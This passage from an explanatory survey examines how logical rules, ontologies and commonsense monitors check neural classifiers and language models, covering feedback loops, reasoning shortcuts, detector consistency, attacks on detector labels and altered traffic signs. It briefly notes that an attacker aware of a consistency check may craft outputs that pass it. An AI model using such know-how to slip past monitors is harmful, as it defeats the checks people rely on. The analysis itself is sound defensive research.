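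Their results also suggest that the referee's benefit depends on the details of the experiment. On UC Merced, the referee scored 2.0 points above the plain network in their experiment, compared with 5.8 in the original paper. Most of the difference comes from the plain network, which scored 80.3 per cent in their experiment, up from 77.5 in the original.

### Returning findings without retraining

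Findings can also go back to a network while it is in use, without changing its weights. A language model can take a finding as part of its next prompt. An ordinary image classifier can't use findings this way because it has no input for an explanation. It gives the same picture the same label every time it runs.

Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, describe a system of this kind. Their example is a small ontology about engines, which covers which components can make which type of engine fail. The system works in five steps:

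1. A language model answers a question, for example with "The battery causes the oil engine to fail".
2. A small classifier matches the sentence to one of a fixed list of logical statements.
3. The system temporarily adds that statement to the ontology, and HermiT, a reasoner for OWL, looks for a contradiction.
4. If there is one, the system writes a new prompt that explains the conflict.
5. The language model answers again, and the check can repeat.

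The second step is a weak point because this type of classifier always chooses something from its list. It could turn a sentence about an overheated battery into a statement about engine failure, and the reasoner would then check a claim that wasn't in the language model's output.

The published test covers four sentences. HermiT found two consistent with the ontology and two inconsistent, as intended, and the system produced an explanation for each conflict. But the researchers simulated the revised answers "via manual feedback", so the test doesn't show how often a language model would correct itself. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti say this needs more study.

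Other research gives some idea of how much feedback itself helps, though none of it uses an ontology. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares models revising flawed answers with and without outside feedback, a control the satellite study lacks. On realistic examples, a large model fixed 70 per cent of the problems without feedback and 89 per cent with it. A small model fixed 26 per cent without feedback and 53 per cent with it. Much of the large model's improvement therefore came from trying again, and comparing only first answers with revised ones would have attributed all of it to the feedback.

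*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and failed tests for 32 programming problems that models had often got wrong. All four improved on their single-attempt scores, though two improved much less than the other two. Some of this gain may come from having several attempts.

A model can fail to correct its answer even when the feedback is good. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received feedback from a second model that had access to nearly complete correct answers, but they still failed to correct some of their own. For the strongest model tested, most of the remaining errors came from resistance to the feedback rather than from faults in it. An ontology's explanation would usually be less informative, because it identifies a contradiction but not the right answer.

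A model's resistance to correction isn't always bad for a reliability check, because the ontology may be wrong. If the ontology omits a real way for a battery to damage an oil engine, a model that accepts every correction will give up a correct answer. The system should therefore keep the first answer and record whether it conflicted with the ontology. Only the first answer is independent of the finding, so if the second agrees with the ontology, that is little evidence that either is right. The model's weights also haven't changed, so it may make the same mistake the next time someone asks.

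### Fewer errors but weaker agreement

Retraining can remove recurring errors, but the classifier may also learn the reasoner's mistakes, and the comparison between them then detects less.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the classifier starts with 100 errors, and the reasoner with independent errors raises an alarm on 90 of them. Suppose retraining on the reasoner's findings fixes 70 of those 90, but also makes the classifier copy the reasoner's wrong label on 30 images the classifier used to get right.

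| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 900 | 940 |
| Images on which the two agree | 730 | 830 |
| Agreed labels that are right | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| Alarms | 270 | 170 |
| Errors that raise no alarm | 10 | 40 |
| Correct labels if a person reviews every alarm | 990 | 960 |

If nobody reviews the alarms, feedback is better because it produces 40 more correct labels. If a person reviews all of them, feedback saves 100 reviews but leaves four times as many errors. Feedback also raises the rate of agreement from 73 to 83 per cent, so an engineer who watched only that rate might wrongly conclude that the labels had become safer to accept without review.

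The number of mistakes a classifier would copy from the reasoner depends on the method. In the satellite system, the correct labels limit the copying because the network can learn when a finding is misleading. The risk is greater when the rule is part of the training target and correct labels are scarce.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested an extreme case by training networks to read handwritten digits without the label "6" in the training data. They supplied a rule instead: if a picture turned upside down looks like a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, or by never classifying the upside-down picture as a 9.

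| Training | Sixes read correctly | Sixes that violate the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 67.0% |
| Semantic loss | 0% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 0% | 6.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7% | At most 2.3% |
| MatLP, the team's own method | 92.3% | At most 7.7% |

The network trained without the rule got every six wrong, but a reasoner beside it would have raised an alarm on two thirds of them. The network trained with semantic loss also got every six wrong, and the reasoner would have raised no alarms, so the rule could no longer catch the errors it was meant to prevent. Feedback can work as hoped, as it did with DeepStochLog and MatLP, but the other five methods that used the rule read no more than 8 per cent of the sixes correctly.

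The same figures allow a rough comparison of the kind missing from the satellite study. If a system had left the first network frozen and changed its label to "6" at every violation, it would have labelled 67 per cent of the sixes correctly, better than five of the seven retrained networks and well below the other two. It might also have mislabelled some other digits, which the figures don't cover. On a second collection of digits, the frozen network violated the rule on only 7.7 per cent of sixes, so direct correction would have achieved little. MatLP reached 42.4 per cent there and DeepStochLog 56.6.

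Researchers say a network has learned a reasoning shortcut when its answers comply with the knowledge but the concepts behind them are wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. The system can confuse the two without increasing its training error, because both require it to stop. Shortcuts can occur even when the knowledge is complete and correct and the data contain no noise.

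*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. If a network learns only from axioms that treat two labels alike, such as road and railroad, it can swap them and the reasoner will not detect the error.

Adding a constraint can rule out wrong readings that fit the training data, but the network may not benefit. Takemura and Inoue also trained networks on pictures of digits with only the sums given: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can satisfy all four while reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. With this extra sum, accuracy rose from 41.1 to 97.4 per cent under the training method NeurASP and from 41.1 to 68.3 per cent under MatLP, but stayed at 19.1 per cent under semantic loss and 0.2 per cent under DeepProbLog.

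An engineer who wants to retrain the classifier on the reasoner's findings and still use the reasoner as a check can keep some of the evidence out of the feedback. In Stockholm, the network could learn from the estimated shadows and elevations while the measured heights were used only for checking, so the retrained network could not adapt to those measurements. The engineer could also keep an unchanged copy of the first network. Where the two networks give different labels, a person could look at a sample and count how often the feedback replaced a right label with a wrong one.

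## Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attacks

A reliability check matters most when a classifier is given images unlike those it was trained on, because it tends to make the most mistakes then. The images may show thicker fog or a different city, or someone may have tampered with them. Written rules are attractive here because, unlike a network's weights, they need not depend on the training images. The rule that one object can't be both a pedestrian and a vehicle, for example, holds in a snowstorm as well as on a clear day.

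### Rules that hold in any weather

Shakarian and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A distribution, in their sense, is the mix of inputs a system receives, such as foggy photographs of one city. They call a warning sign "error detecting" for a class and a distribution d if

P(label is right | sign present, d) ≤ P(label is right | d)

Withdrawing the flagged labels lowers precision unless the alarms meet this standard. The sign is distribution invariant across a set of distributions if the alarms meet the standard in all of them.

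The definition is weaker than it seems, because it allows the two rates to be equal, so a sign unrelated to errors also qualifies. By Bayes' rule, a sign is error detecting exactly when it appears on at least as large a share of wrong labels as of right ones. This doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a classifier can get much worse in fog without the sign losing this property.

Shakarian and colleagues write that logical inconsistency "clearly meets these criteria", but it can fail to meet them. Their definition concerns one class at a time, whereas a contradiction between two labels shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a network labels 100 cars "Toyota" in fog, and 40 of them are really Dodges. It also gives those 40 the country "Japan", since the same misreading affects both labels. For 12 of the 60 real Toyotas, it gets only the country wrong and outputs "US".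 The rule that no Toyota is American then flags only those 12 cars, all of which are correctly labelled "Toyota". Withdrawing that label from them lowers its precision from 60 per cent to 48 out of 88, or about 55 per cent.

### When the rule holds but the facts fail

A reasoner also needs facts, and the symbol extraction that supplies them can fail in the same conditions as the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images "outdoor warehouse", and the reasoner raises an alarm whenever its facts include a ceiling. With a clean lens, 100 of the labels are wrong, all on images of indoor warehouses. An object detector reports a ceiling in 90 per cent of the images that have one and in 5 per cent of those that don't. When the lens gets dirty, the number of wrong labels rises to 300.

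| | Clean lens | Dirty lens, facts from a site plan | Dirty lens, facts from the same camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that raise an alarm | 90 of 100 | 270 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Right labels that raise an alarm | 45 of 900 | 35 of 700 | 140 of 700 |
| Labels without an alarm that are right | 98.8% | 95.7% | 72.7% |

The axiom about ceilings is equally true in all three columns. The site plan, which shows whether the camera is under a roof, is as accurate as the detector was with a clean lens, and using it lets the check remove most of the extra errors. When the facts come from the dirty camera instead, the labels that pass the check are hardly more accurate than the 70 per cent the classifier achieves alone. If the detector also began to report ceilings in more than 30 per cent of the outdoor images, the alarm would no longer even be error detecting.

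### Choosing among detectors by consistency

Shakarian and colleagues leave open whether consistency with domain knowledge can help correct labels as well as flag them. All three also worked on the first paper by Leiva and colleagues, which tests this with several object detectors in unfamiliar weather.

The images came from a flight simulator and show a city from the air, with four classes: pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. The team trained six detectors, one each on rain, snow, fog, falling maple leaves, dust and clear weather. They then tested the detectors, without retraining any, on 15 sets of images, most of which mix several kinds of weather.

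The method is called consistency-based abduction. Abduction means looking for an explanation that would account for what has been observed, and here the explanation is a list of which detectors to trust for which classes. The program looks for the list that keeps the most labels while the rate of conflicts stays within a limit, δ, that the engineer sets. Before the search, error rules remove individual labels that look suspicious. A small invented example with two detectors and four objects shows how the parts fit together:

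| Object | Rain detector | Snow detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle | Nothing |
| 2 | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
| 3 | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
| 4 | Nothing | Vehicle |

If the program accepts every label, objects 2 and 3 each get two. With δ at zero, it has to discard either the rain detector's pedestrian labels, which leaves four labels, or the snow detector's vehicle labels, which leaves three. It discards the pedestrian labels, which keeps more labels but is wrong if objects 2 and 3 are pedestrians.

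Now suppose an error rule removes the vehicle labels from objects 2 and 3 because the objects are far too small to be vehicles. No conflicts remain, so the program can use both detectors for every class and keeps four labels, including the two pedestrians. The consistency rule shows that there is an error, and the error rules provide evidence about which label to drop.

The program makes each decision for a whole batch of images. If it rejects the rain detector's pedestrian labels, it rejects them in every image, keeping only those that another detector also gives. It therefore needs a collection of images from the new conditions before it can decide, unlike a reasoner that checks one photograph at a time.

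Averaged over the published scores for the 15 sets, the exact version of the method reached an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the best single detector on each set and 0.20 for a majority vote. On the hardest set, which mixed all the weather effects, the scores were 0.21, 0.18 and 0.05. Most of the method's output on that set was wrong or missing, because it can only choose among labels that some detector has produced. Leiva and colleagues also appear to have chosen δ using test-set scores, which would inflate the method's results somewhat.

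The majority vote's score is suspiciously low, since single detectors averaged 0.35. In their later paper, Leiva and colleagues used six newer detectors on the same 15 sets and compared several ways of voting. A plurality vote among the detectors that detected an object averaged 0.64, just above the exact method's 0.63. When a failure to detect an object also counted as a vote, the average fell to 0.46. The majority vote in the first paper may have scored low for a similar reason.

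In both papers, the team used the correct answers to group detections by object. In the later tests on simulated images, they also removed detections that matched no real object. This excludes one of the errors that bad weather is likely to cause, since fog and dust can make a detector report things that aren't there.

### Written clues and learned clues

Written clues can be hard to use in an unfamiliar place. For example, checking that a pedestrian is standing on a street requires a map of where the streets are in the picture, which may not be available. The later paper's clues, which were learned from the detectors' own features, avoid this problem and gave F1 scores within 0.002 of those with written clues.

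The two kinds of clue flagged mostly different detections, so they don't contain the same information. On one test set, at a medium strictness setting, Leiva and colleagues counted 3,347 detections that only the learned clues flagged, 4,921 that only the written ones flagged, and 405 that both flagged, which is under 5 per cent of all flagged detections.

Combining the written and learned clues didn't help. On the hardest set, the written clues alone gave an F1 of 0.344 and the learned clues alone gave 0.342. Removing every label that either kind flagged gave 0.330, and removing only those that both flagged gave 0.329. Leiva and colleagues think the stricter filter discards too many valid labels.

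The scores are more likely to be nearly identical because neither kind of clue had much influence on the result. The plurality vote, which uses no clues, did just as well. The learned clues were also weak by themselves. On average they caught about 19 per cent of a detector's errors, and about 74 per cent of their flags were right. A run with no error rules would show how much either kind of clue contributes.

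The experiment also didn't remove all the written knowledge. Both versions keep the rule that an object can't have two exclusive labels, which should hold in any weather. The learned clues replaced knowledge about sizes and places, which is more likely to change from one city to the next.

### Corrupted labels

Leiva and colleagues then simulated an attacker who makes three of the six detectors give the same wrong label for an object. This is hard on a vote. If the other three detectors all see the object and label it correctly, the result is a tie, and if one of them misses it, the wrong label wins. These are the average F1 scores as the attack affects more objects:

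| Method | No attack | 40% of objects | 90% of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Plurality vote, ties go to the most confident detector | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Plurality vote without that tie-break | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Consistency method, fast version | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Consistency method, exact version | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The exact version scored higher under heavy corruption, at 0.42 against 0.35, although its own score had fallen by a third. It was also slower, taking 4 to 6 minutes per test set without an attack, compared with 2 to 20 seconds for the fast version. The fast version was only slightly better than the vote.

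This attack changed the labels but apparently not the images or the detectors' features. A false "vehicle" label then appears with features typical of a pedestrian, the kind of mismatch the learned clues can detect. Tampering with the image would usually change the features too, so the advantage might be smaller.

The team also tried the method on real aerial photographs, with one detector for colour images and one for infrared. The two detectors rarely contradicted each other, so the consistency rule had almost no contradictions to detect. The method scored 0.672, the same as a vote and slightly below the infrared detector alone (0.680). When the simulated attacker changed one detector's label for 90 per cent of objects, the exact and fast versions of the method scored 0.395 and 0.410, and the vote scored 0.376. The method had missed ordinary errors on which both detectors agreed, but it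 could use the disagreements that the attack created.

An attacker who knows that a system checks for consistency may be able to produce wrong outputs that satisfy the check.

### Traffic signs and their shapes

Tests on tampered images come from Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Their main network recognises traffic signs, and helper models look for simpler things, such as a sign's shape or what is printed on it. Two kinds of rule connect the helpers to the label:

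- A preventive rule states what the label requires. A stop sign must be an octagon.
- A permissive rule states what is enough for the label. If a sign has the word "STOP" on it, it is a stop sign.

Preventive rules have the same form as the axiom about warehouses and ceilings, and permissive rules supply the positive evidence that such axioms lack. But neither kind is absolute here. Each rule has a weight, learned from labelled examples, and so does the main network's answer. Leaving aside a term for how common each answer is, the system calculates

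P(answer) ∝ exp(total weight of everything the answer agrees with)

Suppose the main network outputs "stop sign" with a weight of 2, and the octagon rule has a weight of 3. If the shape detector finds no octagon, "stop sign" agrees only with the network and scores 2, while "not a stop sign" agrees with the octagon rule and scores 3. The probability of a stop sign is e² / (e² + e³), or about 0.27, so the system rejects the network's label. If the detector finds an octagon, the probability is about 0.88.

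Gürel and colleagues prove that the combined system is more accurate than the main network if the helpers' truth rates exceed their false rates by a large enough margin on both ordinary and attacked images. A helper's truth rate, α, is how often it supports an answer when that answer is right, and its false rate, ε, is how often it supports the answer when it is wrong. The required margin shrinks as the number of helpers grows, and it is larger if the main network is already accurate.

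In an extreme case, the main network is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on attacked ones. With n helpers of each kind, all with the same rates, and both answers equally common, the combined accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With three helpers of each kind, a truth rate of 0.9 and a false rate of 0.1, this guarantees about 98 per cent accuracy. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it guarantees only 21 per cent, less than a coin toss would give.

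The proof assumes that the models fail independently of one another once it is known what the sign is and whether someone has attacked the image. That assumption is easier to accept for an attack aimed at one network than for fog, which covers the whole sign. The results fit this distinction:

| Test images | Main network alone | With helpers and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 99.4% | 98.3% |
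| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Changed contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Changed brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Stop signs altered to mislead the main network | 5% | 87.5% |

The rules raised accuracy by 82.5 percentage points on the altered stop signs but by only 1.9 in fog. The alterations targeted the main network, so the helpers could probably still detect the octagon. Fog presumably made the shapes and symbols harder for every model to detect. The stop-sign figure may come from only a few images, since all the published scores for that test are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a set of 40. Gürel and colleagues also report gains against many other attacks, including some designed against the whole system.

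They acknowledge that experts have to write new rules for each application. A rule that is reliable in one place can also be false in another. In Japan, for example, stop signs are triangles, so the octagon rule would count against every correct stop-sign label.

### Commonsense monitors

Some knowledge about the world applies to almost any scene. Gilpin's *Reasonableness Monitors* proposes that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbouring parts are doing. If it can't, that is evidence that a part has failed or been subverted, or that communication between parts has broken down.

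Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, describes a monitor for systems that put a scene into words. It works as follows:

1. A program splits a description, such as "a wall crossing the street", into an actor, an action and an object.
2. It looks these up in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge.
3. A reasoner applies rules for the type of action. Something that moves, for example, must be alive or have something else propelling it.
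4. The monitor outputs a verdict, reasonable or unreasonable, with an explanation.

In an example from Gilpin's slides, the monitor checks the description "a mailbox crossing the street". It retrieves the facts that a mailbox is heavy, doesn't move and is usually found near a street. A mailbox in the scene is plausible because mailboxes are usually near streets, but the crossing contradicts the fact that they don't move.

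Unusual conditions can make such rules cause false alarms. A tree doesn't normally hit a car, but it can in a storm. Gilpin's monitor accepts a description of this because it has a rule, which somebody had to add, that a storm can propel things that don't move by themselves. A flood can also carry a mailbox across a street, and a monitor without a rule about floods would reject a true description of that in conditions where the vision system needs checking.

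The monitor hasn't had a hard test. Gilpin had no deployed system to run it on, so she wrote 100 scene descriptions, half of them unreasonable, and 24 driving situations. The driving situations cover every combination of four traffic-light states, three manoeuvres and whether a pedestrian is present. The monitor judged all 24 correctly. Gilpin considers this unsurprising with so few combinations and expects lower accuracy with more complex rules. In a separate study, 100 people rated how convincing the explanations were, averaging 3.94 out of 5. These ratings measure whether people believe the explanations, but people can find an explanation convincing even when the description is wrong.

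A description can be reasonable but false. If fog or tampering makes the vision system describe a waiting pedestrian as a mailbox beside the road, no rule about movement applies, so the monitor accepts the mistake. To catch it, the monitor would need another source of information about the same scene. Gilpin (2020) later placed these monitors inside a larger architecture that reconciles inconsistencies between the parts of a machine, so a mistake that passes one monitor can still conflict with another part's output.
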